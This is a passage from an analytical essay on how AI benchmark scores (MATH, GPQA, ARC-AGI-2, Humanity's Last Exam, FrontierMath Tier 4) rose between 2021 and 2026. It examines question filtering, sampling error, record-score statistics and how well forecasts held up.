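On June 30, 2022, less than sixteen months later, Google's Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH with 540 billion parameters. Professional forecasters in a contest organized by the research group behind MATH had predicted 12.7% for that date. Minerva had received extra training on scientific and mathematical text, and it wrote out its working and chose its most common answer over many attempts. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models scored lower when made to write out their working first. They were right that larger versions of their models would not be enough, but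 researchers soon found the missing methods. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 was solving about 95% of the problems.

GPQA, the graduate-level science test, stopped being hard for models more quickly. It has 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working toward doctorates in the relevant fields got 65% right, while skilled non-experts got 34% despite spending an average of over 30 minutes with web access. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, when the test was released. Epoch AI recorded 60% for o1-mini in September 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025.

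On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, the top three models scored between 94.7% and 95.5%, a gap of less than two questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power," although a model that scored 95% came out little more than two years after the test.

| Test | Published | First score | Later scores | Time to last score shown |
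|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) | 5% in 2024; 88% in December 2024 | 5 years |
| MMLU | 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | 86% in March 2023; above 90% by January 2025 | About 4 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% (best model) | 50% in June 2022; about 95% in September 2024 | 3.5 years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 87% in July 2025; 95% in February 2026 | 2 years, 3 months |

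Only two of these tests began near zero. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU and GPQA. Subtracting 25 points and dividing by 75 roughly corrects for this, lowering GPT-3's 44% on MMLU to 25% and GPT-4's 39% on GPQA to 19%. Phan and colleagues cited papers on ARC-AGI and GPQA when they wrote that models had gone "from near-zero to near-perfect performance in a short timeframe." GPQA scores fit the "near-perfect" part of that description better than the "near-zero" part.

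These cases are also famous partly because their scores rose so dramatically. Akhtar and colleagues studied a broader sample and found that, by their index, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. The difference was not statistically significant, and a low index doesn't mean that a test is unsolved. In the contest that included MATH, models also improved more slowly than forecasters expected on one of the four tests, which uses images altered to cause errors. Scores that start near zero often rise, but the famous examples probably exaggerate how often and how fast this happens.

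### GPT-5 and the choice of comparison

The distinction between a level and a trend came up again in August 2025, when journalists described GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, objected that the journalists were making an uneven comparison. They judged GPT-5 against rivals that were a few months old, whereas GPT-4, which they remembered as a huge advance, had come out 34 months after GPT-3 with little in between.

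New Scientist had reported that GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 were smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter named MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by 42 points, from 44% to 86%, which left GPT-5 at most 14 points to gain. On HumanEval, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%, so a second gain of 67 points was also impossible. GPT-5's gain on HumanEval was the larger one when measured by the reduction in the failure rate, since GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed only a fifth as many as GPT-4.

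Epoch AI made its own comparison and found dramatic gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the tests that people cared about in each period. Its method favored finding progress, because it looked in particular for tests on which the earlier model had struggled. Epoch acknowledged that its choice of tests was subjective, and that a five-point gain can mean more near the top of a scale than in the middle.

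A better measure for this purpose is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has no fixed ceiling like that of a percentage score. Obsolete gives METR's estimates as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch puts the two improvements at 36-fold and 25-fold. Obsolete conceded that this suggested a relative slowdown, but noted that the second gap was also five months shorter. Dividing the months by the number of doublings corrects for that:

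$$\frac{34}{\log_2 36}\approx 6.6\ \text{months},\qquad \frac{29}{\log_2 25}\approx 6.2\ \text{months}$$

The time horizon therefore doubled slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. With only three models, the difference is too small to show that progress sped up, but the result is hard to reconcile with a stall. METR's tasks are mostly programming work, so Marcus could still be right that models have hit a wall on some abilities while progressing on others.

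### Predictions that could fail

Skeptics reasonably objected that if every low score is a starting point, no low score can count against progress, and that once models solve one test, their makers can always point to the next. One skeptic wrote in a 2025 forum exchange that expecting rapid progress toward AGI was compatible with almost any current level of performance. People had made the same argument before ChatGPT and before the Go program AlphaGo.

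The objection works against people who say only that scores will rise eventually, but not against forecasts with a number and a date, which several people on the early-progress side made. Phan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. The claim was cautious, since an event can be plausible and still not happen. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature* after that date had passed, omits the sentence but keeps the remark about tests going from near-zero to near-perfect.

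A bolder forecaster, posting as chatgpt21, predicted a score of 75% on the exam by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, marked the prediction false and listed Gemini 3 Pro's 37.2% as the highest score. The failed prediction shows that evidence could count against the optimistic view.

The largest set of dated forecasts came from an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI later analyzed with the organizers. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the survey included many of the optimists the skeptics were arguing with. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey listed a starting score of 2%, updated to 24% after OpenAI announced o3's result, so people who answered late had a much easier question. If the score had stayed at 24%, the median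 forecast would have been 16 points too high.

The respondents guessed too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with some arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. The best model reached 80.9%. On a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Experts in another survey may have underestimated progress by more. Their median forecast for a hard programming test was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from results released soon afterward that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

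But accurate forecasts of test scores do not settle the argument about AGI, because a person could predict the rise in scores correctly and still think AGI was decades away. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

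## Whether the low scores were built in by the choice of questions

Test makers can all but guarantee low first scores by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam had a written rule requiring this. Mathematicians writing for FrontierMath's Tier 4 could earn money for each problem a leading model failed to solve. ARC Prize instead chose the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by testing them on people. A low score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore better evidence of a real weakness, and skeptics had good reason to rely on it most.

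### What filtering does to a score

Take a pool of 1,000 questions and a model that answers 700 of them reliably. On each of the other 300, it has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Its expected score on the whole pool is

$$\frac{700+0.1\times 300}{1000}=73\%$$

Now a test maker tries every question on the model once and throws out the ones it answers correctly. That removes the 700 questions the model reliably gets right, along with about 30 others that it happened to get right. Around 270 are left, and the model scores about 10% when it takes this shorter test.

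The same model would still score 10% if the pool had contained 7,000 easy questions instead of 700, so the filtered score gives no information about how much the model can already do.

Filtering also makes later gains look larger, so it weakens optimists' arguments from a steep rise as well as skeptics' arguments from a low start. Suppose the next model has a 50% chance of answering each of the 300 hard questions correctly. It would score 85% on the full pool, a gain of 12 points, but 50% on the filtered test, a gain of 40 points.

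The effect is strongest for the model that did the filtering. A second model that also scored 73% on the pool but made unrelated mistakes would still score 73% on the filtered questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a milder version of this in experiments with 18 older language models. Filtering made the tests harder in general, but it lowered scores most for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking of the models depended on which one had done the filtering. The paper advises against judging a filtered test's difficulty by the scores of the models that filtered it.

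### Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to try each question on several models before submitting it. Phan and colleagues list GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. A question with a short exact answer could be submitted only if every model answered it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could be submitted even if one model got it right, since the model might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the makers encouraged contributors to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options.

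*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the number of questions left after each step:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Contributors try questions on the models | About 13,000, from more than 70,000 attempts |
| Experts review the questions and help refine them | About 6,000 |
| Organizers and expert reviewers approve the final questions | 2,500 public ones, plus a private set |

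Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, so the figures don't reveal what share of expert questions the models could answer. Still, fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that went on to review, which suggests that the filter removed a great deal. (It also let through questions with a wrong stored answer, because a model that answered one correctly appeared to fail.)

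The filter most affected the launch scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, which ranged from 2.7% to 8.0%. If each of the multiple-choice questions (24% of the exam) had five options, random guessing on them alone would earn about 4.8% of the marks. Three of the four models scored less than that. Some questions have more than five options, which lowers the figure for guessing, but scores this close to chance are to be expected on a test made of questions a model has already answered incorrectly.

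The panel models scored above zero because their answers vary from one run to the next. The makers noticed this and chose to keep questions the models sometimes answered correctly, rather than filter more aggressively.

Models outside the panel did only a little better. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6% and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out after the exam, 7.8%. The highest launch score was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the text questions. These scores would probably have been much higher if the models' mistakes had been unrelated to the panel's. The questions were therefore hard for most models of the time, including those that weren't used to choose them.

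However, the exam can't measure how far models were behind experts, although Phan and colleagues took the low scores to highlight a significant gap. A set of questions that models have already failed shows that a gap exists somewhere, but not how wide it is across a whole subject. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) had raised this objection to filtering in general, arguing that it can remove questions that test skills the filtering model already has, so that the test covers only part of the task. Professors would also do badly on an exam built from questions that models answer and professors miss.

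### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 used a reward to filter its problems. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a mathematician would receive $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. At the two-day retreat in Berkeley in May 2025, thirty mathematicians split into groups of six and competed to write problems that they could solve but the model could not.

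Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia who also consults for Epoch AI, gave the model a problem that he said experts would recognize as an open question in number theory, suitable for a good PhD student. The model read about the subject, worked on a simpler version and gave a correct answer in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found 10 problems that the model could not solve.

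Research in Poland (2025) gives a similar account, based on an interview with Bartosz Naskręcki, who contributed a Tier 4 problem with a 13-page solution. The mathematicians tried their problems on advanced models, revised them so they wouldn't be too easy, and discarded many proposals.

The filter seems to have been looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Judges awarding a prize for the best problem were to consider how long each would remain unsolved by AI, but Epoch AI's page for the meeting has no rule that a model had to fail a problem before it could be included. When Tier 4 appeared, o4-mini solved three of the 48 private problems, even though the mathematicians had been trying to write problems it could not solve. Perhaps some problems were included without o4-mini failing them first, or perhaps it failed them once and solved them on a second try.

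Tier 4's launch scores were thus low partly because the mathematicians dropped problems that models had solved. Nobody outside the project can tell how much this lowered the scores, since the number of dropped problems hasn't been published. The filter probably lowered the scores of weaker models too. A filter based on o4-mini would tend to remove the problems that GPT-4.1 could solve, because o4-mini would also have been able to solve most of them. GPT-4.1's score of 0% therefore doesn't show that it couldn't solve any research-level problems.

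### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested its candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct answer. *ARC-AGI-2* reports 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, many of which didn't make it into the final benchmark. A puzzle advanced only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within their first two attempts. (About a third of the puzzles had more than one.)

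The staff then looked for near-duplicates, meaning pairs of puzzles that a single program could probably solve. They put the puzzles that most people found easy into the public training set. They also balanced the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.

The designers didn't use a language model at any step of this process, so they didn't filter out puzzles that o3 or GPT-4o could solve. Nothing in the selection would have stopped a model from scoring 60% at launch.

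AI systems did influence the kinds of puzzles the designers wrote, though, because the designers wanted puzzles that were hard for machines, and in particular ones that would resist brute-force search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, says the first version was vulnerable because most of its puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning and the rules followed statistical patterns that a system could exploit. The new puzzles combine rules and have larger grids and more objects, and some define their own symbols. In one, colored rectangles with holes in them act as a key, and the solver must give each shape the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The designers had found that frontier models were especially bad at puzzles like this.

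The new puzzles appear to resist brute force, as intended. Icecuber, a program-search system from the 2020 contest, scored 17.0% on the old puzzles and 1.6% on the new ones. But ARChitects, the winning entry in the 2024 contest, fell even further, from 56.0% to 2.5%, so the new puzzles were hard for more than one kind of system.

A critic could say that this also amounts to filtering, since the designers aimed at known weaknesses. But deleting every question that a model answers correctly will produce a low score even if the model is very good, while puzzles that people solve in two or three minutes produce a low score only if the model is bad at them. The weakness is real even though the designers went looking for it, and they could not have produced the same result with simple arithmetic, for example.

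This makes the plateau argument stronger for ARC-AGI-2 than for the other two tests, whose makers looked for individual questions that models got wrong. The puzzle scores still don't show how often people face such problems outside the test, so they can't measure how far models were behind people in general.

### The human scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's selection method could also have exaggerated the gap by favoring people. It dropped puzzles that fewer than two participants solved, which raised the human average. The effect looks small, since the share of attempted test grids that people solved rose from 62% before selection to 66% afterward. ARC Prize also moved the easiest puzzles into the training set, which partly offset this effect by making the evaluation sets harder for people.

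The published human scores range from 60% to 100% because they measure different things:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average participant's result, as ARC Prize reported it in March 2025 |
| 62% | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts, including those at puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts at the final puzzles |
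| 75% | The success rate on each puzzle, averaged over the puzzles |
| 100% | The share of puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts |

The 66% and the 75% can both come from the same answers. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and five solve it. The success rates for the two puzzles are 100% and 50%, which average 75%. But seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, or 58%. Counting attempts gives more weight to the puzzles that more people tried, so the result is lower if those puzzles were harder.

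An earlier version of *ARC-AGI-2* describes the 66% slightly differently, as the average test-taker's success rate on the tasks they attempted. The two descriptions give similar results if everyone attempted about the same number of tasks. The 60% may be lower because ARC Prize published it in March, while testing continued until May.

The selection rule guaranteed the 100%, but the figure would have been high even without it. If five people each have a 66% chance of solving a puzzle, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least two of them succeed is

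$$1-0.34^5-5\times0.66\times0.34^4\approx 95\%$$

So a group could be credited with solving nearly every puzzle even if each member missed one in three. Pooling attempts raises models' scores too. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, the model solved six problems each time but eight different problems across the two runs.

A model's leaderboard score reflects one solver attempting every puzzle, so the fair comparison is with one person's score, 60% or 66%. Even these figures may overstate human ability a little. ARC Prize counted an attempt only if a participant had looked at the puzzle for more than five seconds, so people could skip a puzzle that looked hard without lowering their average, while a model gets a zero for every puzzle it misses. On the other hand, the participants were ordinary members of the public with limited time. Neither their occupations nor their experience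 with math, programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did.

### Why scores near zero carry little information

Even without a filter, a very hard test is bad at detecting improvement. On Epoch AI's ability curve, again with equally difficult questions and $a_j=1$, a model whose ability is four units below the questions' difficulty scores about 2%, and a gain of one unit raises its score only to 5%. The same gain raises the score of a model whose ability matches the difficulty from 50% to 73%.

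A 3-point gain is also easy to miss, because luck moves scores too. If a model has a true success rate $p$, its score on a test of $n$ questions will typically miss that rate by about one standard error:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On a test the size of Tier 4, with 48 problems, the rise from 2% to 5% is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two scores, while the rise from 50% to 73% is 2.4 times the standard error. A test would need about 290 problems to detect the smaller rise with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), but only 34 to detect the larger one. Real tests mix easier and harder questions, which reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it. Among the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, those with more questions also tended to separate the leading models better.

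The Tier 4 launch scores left wide uncertainty about the models' true success rates. With three correct answers out of 48, o4-mini scored 6%, but the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 1% to 17%. This interval comes from exact binomial probabilities, because adding and subtracting two standard errors would give a negative lower limit. For a model with no correct answers, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

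These ranges overlap so much that the launch scores barely support a ranking. If o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had been equally good, and their three correct answers had been spread at random over their 96 attempts, o4-mini would have gotten all three about 12% of the time. Technical problems added to the uncertainty. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, in July 2025, but Epoch AI reported that network errors and timeouts affected eight of its 48 attempts, and an interrupted attempt generally counted as wrong.

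The same caution applies to later, higher scores on Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro's two runs solved the same number of problems but had only four in common, although they also used different harnesses. Its record of 13% put it one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead Epoch AI called statistically insignificant. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't. Epoch found that even this 30-point difference could be due to chance.

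Humanity's Last Exam has far less sampling error than Tier 4 because it has 2,500 questions. The *Nature* article gives o1's score as 8.0% plus or minus 1.1 points, a 95% interval. Epoch's margins for Tier 4 are single standard errors, so they have to be roughly doubled for comparison. Its "19% (±6%)" for Gemini 3 Pro means that the true rate was probably between about 8% and 33%. The exam therefore had enough questions to distinguish o1 from GPT-4o with confidence, while Tier 4 had too few to distinguish two models with those scores. But the exam's smaller margin of error doesn't correct for filtering, since most of its questions were chosen because models had failed them.

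On ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 puzzles, a score of 3% has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 8%. The paper also has a rule of ignoring scores under 5%, because a model may get a few grids right through a crude shortcut that happens to fit. Differences among the launch models, such as o3's 3.0% against o4-mini's 2.4%, therefore mean almost nothing. The gap between models and people is still meaningful, because even 8% is far below the 60% that an average person scored.

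## How fast the scores rose in 2025 and 2026

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in April 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, models working without tools went from 8% to about 55% in 22 months. The record on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from 6% to 38% between July 2025 and March 2026. In June, Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems and began a new series of scores. All three records were rising in the months around GPT-5's release in August 2025, though GPT-5 scored lower than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2.

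### ARC-AGI-2

Commercial models and contest entries need separate records, because they face different hidden puzzles and the contest entries run offline on a small budget. ARC Prize tests commercial models itself before it vouches for a score. When xAI sent in its results for Grok 4, ARC Prize repeated the test on puzzles that xAI couldn't access, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and it counts unfinished puzzles as wrong.

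Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2025 (The Decoder, *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*), nearly double Claude Opus 4's 8.6% from June. By December, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system from the company Poetiq at 54%. Poetiq had built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% without it.

The steepest climb came that winter. A results page on the directory There's An AI For That, also titled *ARC-AGI-2*, collects the companies' own figures and has Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.2% on February 5, 2026. About a week later Google released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends extra computing power on each question, and it reached 85%. From June onward, ARC Prize's *Results* gives a dated score for each new model. Every row in this table was a new record:

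| Date | System | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | ARC Prize |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | ARC Prize |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 16% | ARC Prize |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | ARC Prize |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% | A forum comment |
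| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, tries to estimate when models overtook the average person. It uses a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper to estimate that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle, out of the nine or ten who typically tried one. That puts the human average at 53% or lower, though the estimate is rough because the figure of nine or ten is an average over all the puzzles, not just the semi-private ones. GPT-5.2 roughly matched that level in December 2025 with 52.9%. Models passed ARC Prize's own human averages of 60% and 66% in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6.

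The winter jump might reflect the shape of Epoch AI's ability curve, which is steepest in the middle, rather than faster progress. To check, one can turn the formula around. With equally difficult puzzles and $a_j=1$, a score of $P$ puts a model's ability at

$$\theta-b=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

units above the puzzles' difficulty. By this measure, the record rose by about 0.4 units a month from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9 units a month from there to Gemini 3 Deep Think, and 0.15 units a month from there to GPT-6.2. The winter jump therefore looks like a real speedup, though the first rate is shaky because it starts from a score close to noise. The later slowdown is harder to interpret. The last few puzzles may be unusually hard, or may have more than one reasonable answer.

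By November 2026, ARC-AGI-2 could barely separate the leading models. GPT-6.2 missed the equivalent of five of the 120 puzzles, and GPT-6 missed six. The top five scores ranged from 93.8% to 95.8%, which gives about 0.96 on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues. The index was almost the same in May 2025, when the top scores were bunched near zero.

Cheaper and smaller models improved too. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% in August 2026, which would have beaten the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified in early December 2025.

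The contest record started later and rose even more steeply. In 2025, NVARC won against a field of 1,455 teams with 24.03% on the private set, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. For 2026, ARC Prize kept the target at 85%, within the computing limits of Kaggle, which hosts the contest (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026). The leaderboard page puts those limits at $50 for 120 puzzles. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the results that the foundation released on December 4 show that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the winning score came from an offline run on hidden puzzles.

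In December 2025 the contest winner trailed the best commercial system by 30 points, and a year later the gap was under five. Contest entries and commercial systems attempted different puzzles, but ARC Prize had balanced the sets so that people found them about equally hard. Four teams scored above 85%, so one lucky entry can't explain the rise.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam depend heavily on whether a model can use tools such as web search. The official leaderboard of Phan and colleagues mainly covers models without them. For models with tools, Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects the figures that developers published up to July 2026. The table shows leading scores from each series:

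| Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | o1: 8.0% | OpenAI Deep Research: 26.6% |
| July–August 2025 | GPT-5: 25.3% | Grok 4 Heavy: 44.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: about 37% | Gemini 3 Pro: 45.8% |
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 Pro: 50.0%; Zoom's own system: 53.0% |
| March 2026 | | GPT-5.4 Pro: 58.7% |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview: 64.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 55.5% (text questions only) | |
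| November 2026 | Official leader: 54.8% | |

Comparing scores achieved with tools to scores achieved without them can suggest false progress or hide real progress. Tools raised GPT-5's score from 25.3% to 35.2% and Grok 4's from 24.5% to 38.6%. On the official leaderboard in August 2025, GPT-5 without tools scored slightly lower than OpenAI Deep Research had with tools in February. With tools, GPT-5 scored almost nine points higher than Deep Research.

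Rovatsos's essay compared a 42% limit for GPT-5 with 44% for Grok 4. In the table, those figures match GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy, the two companies' most expensive versions, both using tools.

A model whose tools include web access might find an answer instead of working it out, because search engines have indexed copies of the exam and papers that discuss it. Zoom marks the systems whose developers mention some kind of filtering, but warns that the filters may be incomplete. It marks Claude Mythos Preview but not Grok 4.

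Leaving out the questions with images also raises scores. Grok 4 Heavy got 44.4% on the full exam and 50.7% on the text questions alone. The 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses only the 2,158 text questions and grades a single answer to each. The model also had Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. It would probably have scored somewhat lower on all 2,500 questions, so the official 54.8% in November may be a bigger advance than it looks in the table.

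That official leader was well ahead of the other models. Its score had a margin of error of 1.9 points at 95% confidence, and the next three models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, all scored between 46% and 47%.

Calibration improved less clearly than accuracy. The launch models had calibration errors of 73 to 89 points, while the November leader's error was 39. But a model that assigned 94% confidence to every answer and got 54.8% right would also have an error of 39, so the drop could come entirely from more correct answers. The second-place model's error of 20 at 46.5% accuracy is stronger evidence of better calibration, because near certainty on every answer would have produced a much larger error.

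### FrontierMath Tier 4

The first record on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was o4-mini's 6% in July 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported that Google's model had solved five problems, or 10%. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch controlled what it published. Epoch staff entered the problems by hand in the Gemini app, where the model could run code and search the web. Searching is legitimate because the problems are secret and mathematicians look things up too.

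GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13%, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 19% in November. The record reached 31% in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% in March.

Epoch AI also counts the problems that any model has ever solved in any run, which is easy to confuse with the record for a single run. In October 2025 the count was nine problems, or 19%, but no single run had solved more than six. By March 2026 the count was 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of those in one run, or 38% of the benchmark, so the best model had become much more consistent as well as stronger. The ordinary GPT-5.4 needed ten attempts at each problem to reach the same score.

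GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before. It seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. In the ten GPT-5.4 runs, a model also solved another problem for the first time. That problem was written by Naskręcki, the mathematician whose own solution ran to 13 pages.

All these scores are from v1. Epoch AI released v2 on June 12, 2026, correcting 12 Tier 4 problems and dropping seven others, leaving 41 private ones. Scores on the two editions aren't directly comparable, so v2 scores should be recorded separately.

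### What August 2025 looked like at the time

GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, and it lost to Grok 4 on most of these comparisons:

| Test | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 65.7% | About 68% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9% | About 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 35.2% | 38.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, top version | 42.0% | 44.4% |

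A reader who saw only these figures could reasonably have thought that progress had stalled. GPT-5's result looked a little better when cost was considered. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 cost $0.73 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with $2 to $4 for Grok 4.

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in April 2025 to 8.6% in June and 16% in July. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 scored 9.9% on that test, compared with 6.5% for o3 on its high setting. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored about three times o1's launch score. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was only a month old when GPT-5 was released, too new to show a trend, but its record score doubled by October.

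The record after $t$ releases is the highest score so far:

$$M_t=\max(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_t)$$

The record score, $M_t$, does not change when a new release falls short of it. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 shows only which company is ahead. Concluding that the whole field has stopped improving would require $M_t$ to stay flat through many releases, including some from the strongest companies.

New entries usually fall short of the record, even when scores are rising fast. ARC Prize lists 37 entries after Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, up to November 20. Only three of them, all from OpenAI, set a new record on ARC-AGI-2, raising it from 89.2% to 95.8%. Many of the other 34 were small, cheap models that nobody expected to lead, but they also included Claude Opus 5.5 and several versions of Gemini 4.

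xAI's later results show how misleading one company can be. Grok 4 had led the test in July 2025. Grok 4.6 scored 67.1% in August 2026, and Grok 4.7 dropped to 61.4% in September, less than three weeks after GPT-6 had reached 95.0%. Someone following only xAI would have seen a decline at the moment when the test was close to solved.

Record scores, however, tend to be slightly higher than the best model's true ability, because lucky results can raise the record but unlucky ones can't lower it. This effect is stronger when many companies take the test. If a model solves half of 120 puzzles, its score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Luck of that size could explain an occasional new record, but not a rise from 3% to above 90%.

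### How the forecasts turned out

Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. Without tools, the highest score was about 37%, from Gemini 3 Pro. With tools, whether models passed 50% depends on details that the forecast didn't specify. OpenAI reported exactly 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, which reaches the threshold but doesn't pass it. Zoom reported 53.0% for its own system on December 29. On the text questions alone, Grok 4 Heavy had reached 50.7% in July.

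The launch scores behind the forecast came from models without tools, and the exam's official leaderboard mainly covers such models. By that standard, the forecast was about 13 points too high. Models without tools passed 50% during 2026.

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* was a small play-money market. At the end of October 2025, its traders gave a 50% chance that the year's best score would fall between 10% and 20%, and a 28% chance that it would fall between 20% and 30%. The year ended at 19%, which was fairly easy to predict because GPT-5 Pro had already reached 13% and only two months remained. In January the record jumped to 31%. The traders had given only an 18% chance to a score of 30% or more by the end of December, so the same forecast would have looked too cautious if the deadline had been a month later.

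Traders on a related market were too cautious even with the original deadline. They gave a 34% chance that a model would pass 40% on FrontierMath before 2026, and the best result in 2025 was 40.7%.

Bouchard's guess that the top ARC-AGI-2 score might still be below 60% on January 1, 2026 was also only narrowly right. The top score on that date was six points below 60%, and five weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2%.

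The commenter who mentioned Gemini 3 Deep Think's 85% hadn't thought a score that high was possible, and still predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. The prediction seemed reasonable because the post's discussion had raised the possibility that some puzzles had two or three equally valid solutions. A test full of such puzzles would have kept even an ideal solver well below 95%. GPT-6 scored exactly 95.0% in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored higher in November.

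Scores rose so quickly that winter that moving a deadline by a few weeks could turn a good forecast into a bad one. An accurate forecast for one date was therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the trend.

### Why Humanity's Last Exam rose most slowly

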